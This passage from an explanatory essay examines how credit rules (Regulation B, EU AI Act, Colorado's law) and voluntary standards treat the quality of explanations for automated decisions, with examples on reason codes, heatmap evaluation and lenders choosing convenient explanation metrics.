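The commentary also requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", a criterion close to faithfulness that counting the reasons can't check. It gives no measure of accuracy, but it suggests two ways for lenders that use a scoring system to select the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

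These two methods can give different reasons. In the invented example below, an applicant needs 85 points and gets 45.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 15 | 33 | 18 | 35 | 20 |
| Income | 20 | 32 | 12 | 45 | 25 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 20 | 10 | 18 | 8 |

The first method gives debt as the main reason and the second gives income, and the commentary allows both. Neither method tests whether a better score on the main reason would have changed the decision. If the applicant had scored 33 points for debt, as people who barely passed typically do, her total would be 63 and the lender would still refuse her.

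In a scorecard like this, each factor contributes a known number of points. A neural network doesn't assign points to factors, so the lender needs an attribution method such as SHAP to estimate each factor's contribution. The commentary allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but it doesn't explain how to measure similarity. A lender could therefore send four reasons that its model hardly used. That would break the accuracy requirement, but nobody would know without testing the explanation against the model, which the commentary doesn't require.

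The reasons can also be brief. A lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence" and doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

### The status of the credit rules in 2026

The advice about four reasons is still in force, but the CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on how the rules apply to AI. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a 2022 circular on refusals based on complex algorithms, which it withdrew on 12 May 2025. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists a second withdrawn circular, which the CFPB (2024) published in the Federal Register. It covered whether lenders using AI could rely on a checklist of sample reasons that didn't accurately identify the real ones. The accuracy requirement in the commentary still appears to rule this out.

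In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B to remove the "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group, even if it looked neutral. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes. The CFPB's web page for the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, and *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer law organisation NCLC, both describe these changes. The NCLC article gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date. Neither source mentions a change to the requirement to give reasons for refusal, and the commentary still contained the advice about four reasons in late August.

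The amendment may still make explanations less useful to applicants. Suppose a woman learns that a bank refused her credit because of her length of residence, and she can show that this factor mostly excludes people of her national origin. The CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't make the bank liable for that effect alone, so she can do less with the explanation even though it is as accurate as before.

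### Criteria without a measure

The EU's AI Act has two provisions on explanations, each intended for different readers. Article 13 concerns deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. It requires high-risk systems, including most that assess people's creditworthiness, to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", but does not define "sufficiently".

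Article 13 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics were used. For explanations, the instructions only have to describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, so the provider does not have to report a figure for how faithful the explanations are.

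Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Both adjectives describe how useful the explanation is to the reader. A false explanation would presumably not count as meaningful, but the article includes no method for checking whether an explanation is true.

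The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The right to an explanation in Article 86 may be delayed too, because it relies on the same definition of a high-risk system, although it is in a different chapter from those duties.

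The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies earlier, from 1 January 2027. If an automated system materially influences a decision that harms a consumer, such as refusing a loan, the company must provide a "plain language description" of the decision and the system's role in it within 30 days. The law does not set a measure of how plain the language must be. The sentence "Software scored your application and a loan officer reviewed the score" describes the system's role in plain language but gives no reason for the decision.

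Lenders can use their federal refusal notice in Colorado if it also meets the state's requirements, so many applicants will probably get the same reasons as under Regulation B. Colorado's law also lets consumers ask for a human review where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, and must not simply default to it. These requirements resemble appropriate trust, but the definition includes no test of whether reviewers correct the system's mistakes.

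The legislature left the details to the attorney general, whose rules may include standards for describing the system's role in a way consumers can understand. In December 2026, PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reported that the state's Department of Law had adopted rules. They extend the law to loan servicing and debt collection, and specify when a company can decline a request for human review.

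Voluntary standards are also general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. A system should:

- give reasons for its outputs;
- make the reasons meaningful to their intended readers;
- make sure they correctly reflect how it reached the output;
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and with sufficient confidence in its output.

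NIST uses the term "explanation accuracy" for faithfulness, the correctness of the reasons an explanation gives, and noted that researchers were still developing measures of it. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), an international technical specification, describes explanation methods and the objectives they suit. Its stated scope doesn't include acceptance thresholds.

### Measures without a pass mark

In *Evaluating Explainability*, researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) go further than these laws and standards by proposing how to measure each criterion. The paper is not an FDA rule, so manufacturers of medical devices don't have to follow it. The researchers hope it will start a discussion.

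One case study uses a model that finds lesions in mammograms. The images are synthetic, so the researchers know exactly where each lesion is. They used 150 images, half of them with a lesion, and compared two kinds of heatmap. Eigen CAM highlights the main patterns in the model's activations. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the model one at a time to see which ones affect the output.

| Criterion | How the researchers tested it | Result |
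|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Changed the X-ray dose or rotated the image, then compared the heatmaps | Heatmaps varied noticeably although the model's accuracy stayed stable |
| Plausibility | Compared the area around the heatmap's strongest point with the lesion's location | Ablation CAM did significantly better |
| Fidelity | Randomised the model's layers or masked the heatmap's strongest area, then compared heatmaps and accuracy before and after | Ablation CAM did better |
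| Usefulness | Not tested, because it requires medical professionals | None |

One of their measures is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose the heatmap's region and the lesion's are squares of the same size, with one shifted sideways by half its width. They share half a square and cover one and a half, so the IoU is 0.33. That may be enough to direct a radiologist to the right place, but not to show her how far the lesion extends.

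The fidelity results also depend on what the researchers disturbed. When they masked the area that Eigen CAM highlighted, the model's accuracy held up, which suggests that the model didn't rely much on that area. When they randomised the model's layers instead, both methods would have seemed to have high fidelity if judged by accuracy alone. The researchers therefore recommend looking at changes in both the heatmap and accuracy.

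The framework sets no pass mark for any criterion. The researchers want thresholds "defined and justified independently for different applications", because consistency may matter most for one task and fidelity for another. Under their procedure, an explanation method has to pass on consistency, then plausibility, then fidelity, before medical professionals test whether it is useful. This saves the professionals' time, but a company that follows the procedure therefore has to choose at least three pass marks of its own.

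Testing plausibility first can also hide a flawed model, as REX's plausibility rule can. The researchers describe a classifier that uses patient information in the image background to distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. A faithful heatmap would highlight this information and fail the plausibility test. The researchers also advise evaluating plausibility and fidelity independently, which is safer than making one test depend on the result of the other.

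One suggested test of usefulness is to have professionals do the task with and without the explanation. A useful explanation should help them perform better or work faster. A company would still have to decide whether a faster decision is worth having if it's no more accurate.

### Limiting what a poorly explained model may do

Financial supervisors can also restrict how a bank or insurer uses a model that it can't explain well. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reviews the existing rules. It was written for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, but the views are the writers' own, not the bank's. It finds that only a few national authorities have issued specific guidance on the risks of using models, and most of that guidance is about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold. A couple of the guidelines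 mention explainability explicitly, and the others imply it, for example by expecting a bank's board to understand its models.

Authorities also define explainability differently. US agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority describes it as how well people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A table of SHAP scores might meet the first definition but not the second, so a bank operating in both countries could need two explanations of the same model.

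Insurance supervisors have more detailed guidance. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors wants explanations to suit their readers, with more technical detail for auditors than for policyholders. Insurers could have to use tools such as SHAP or LIME alongside a complex model. If those tools aren't good enough or the risks are high, an insurer could consider a simpler model. If a highly complex system can't reach the "desired level of explainability", the insurer should add safeguards such as human oversight. The summary gives no measure of that level.

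Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could accept less explainability in exchange for better performance if a bank manages the risks. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* describes some of their reasons for not insisting on full explainability, including that explanations can be unstable and that there is no ground truth to compare them with.

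For models that calculate capital, one safeguard is an output floor, a minimum that applies whatever the model calculates. Suppose a standard formula requires capital of 100 million euros and the floor is 70% of that. If the bank's model calculates 55 million, the bank must still hold 70 million. Supervisors can enforce this minimum without judging any explanation, but it only limits the harm from holding too little capital and doesn't help a refused applicant who needs to know why the bank turned her down.

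### Who chooses the measure

The table compares these texts by what they say about the quality of an explanation.

| Text | Legally binding | Criterion | Measure | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B and its commentary | Yes, but the advice about four reasons is not a limit | Helpful and accurate reasons | Number of reasons, for helpfulness only | Four |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, once the high-risk duties start | Output that deployers can interpret | None | None |
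| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | Clear and meaningful | None | None |
| Colorado's law | Yes, from January 2027 | Plain language | None | None |
| NIST's principles | No | Meaningful and accurate, among others | None | None |
| FDA researchers' framework | No | Consistency, plausibility, fidelity, usefulness | Several | None |

Lawmakers have good reasons not to specify a measure of explanation quality. A heatmap for a radiologist and a refusal letter for a loan applicant have different purposes, and no single score suits both. A law that set a pass mark would also have to specify a measure and its settings. If researchers later found a flaw in that measure, as they did with scores for feature descriptions, companies would have to keep using it until lawmakers changed the law.

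But when a law leaves the choice open, the company that provides the explanation usually decides. It can then adjust the settings or tune its explanations to one metric, as Seth and Sankarapu feared. They also warned that adversarial inputs can produce explanations that seem robust but fail in practice.

A company can get a poor explanation accepted by choosing which measure to report. If the explanation has a 20% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least one. Real tests overlap, which lowers that chance, but a company can raise it by trying several settings for each test. A requirement for "meaningful" explanations doesn't oblige the company to mention the tests that the explanation failed.

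Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, study explanations that a separate method computes for a model that people can't read directly. They distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones, where the parties' interests conflict. An engineer debugging her own model has no reason to choose a misleading explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan would like its decision to stand, while the applicant may want to challenge it. Different methods and settings give different explanations, and often none is uniquely correct, so the bank can show the applicant only the one that suits it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations are of limited use for achieving the law's transparency goals in adversarial situations.

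A stricter test of faithfulness would prevent only some of this. In the scorecard example, the bank could compare the applicant with the average for people who just passed and cite debt, or with the average for everyone and cite income. If her credit file contains a debt that she has already repaid, the first reason might lead her to the error, while the second gives her little to dispute. Both reasons accurately describe factors that the bank scored, so both would pass a test of faithfulness. The bank would keep this choice unless the rule specified which average to use.
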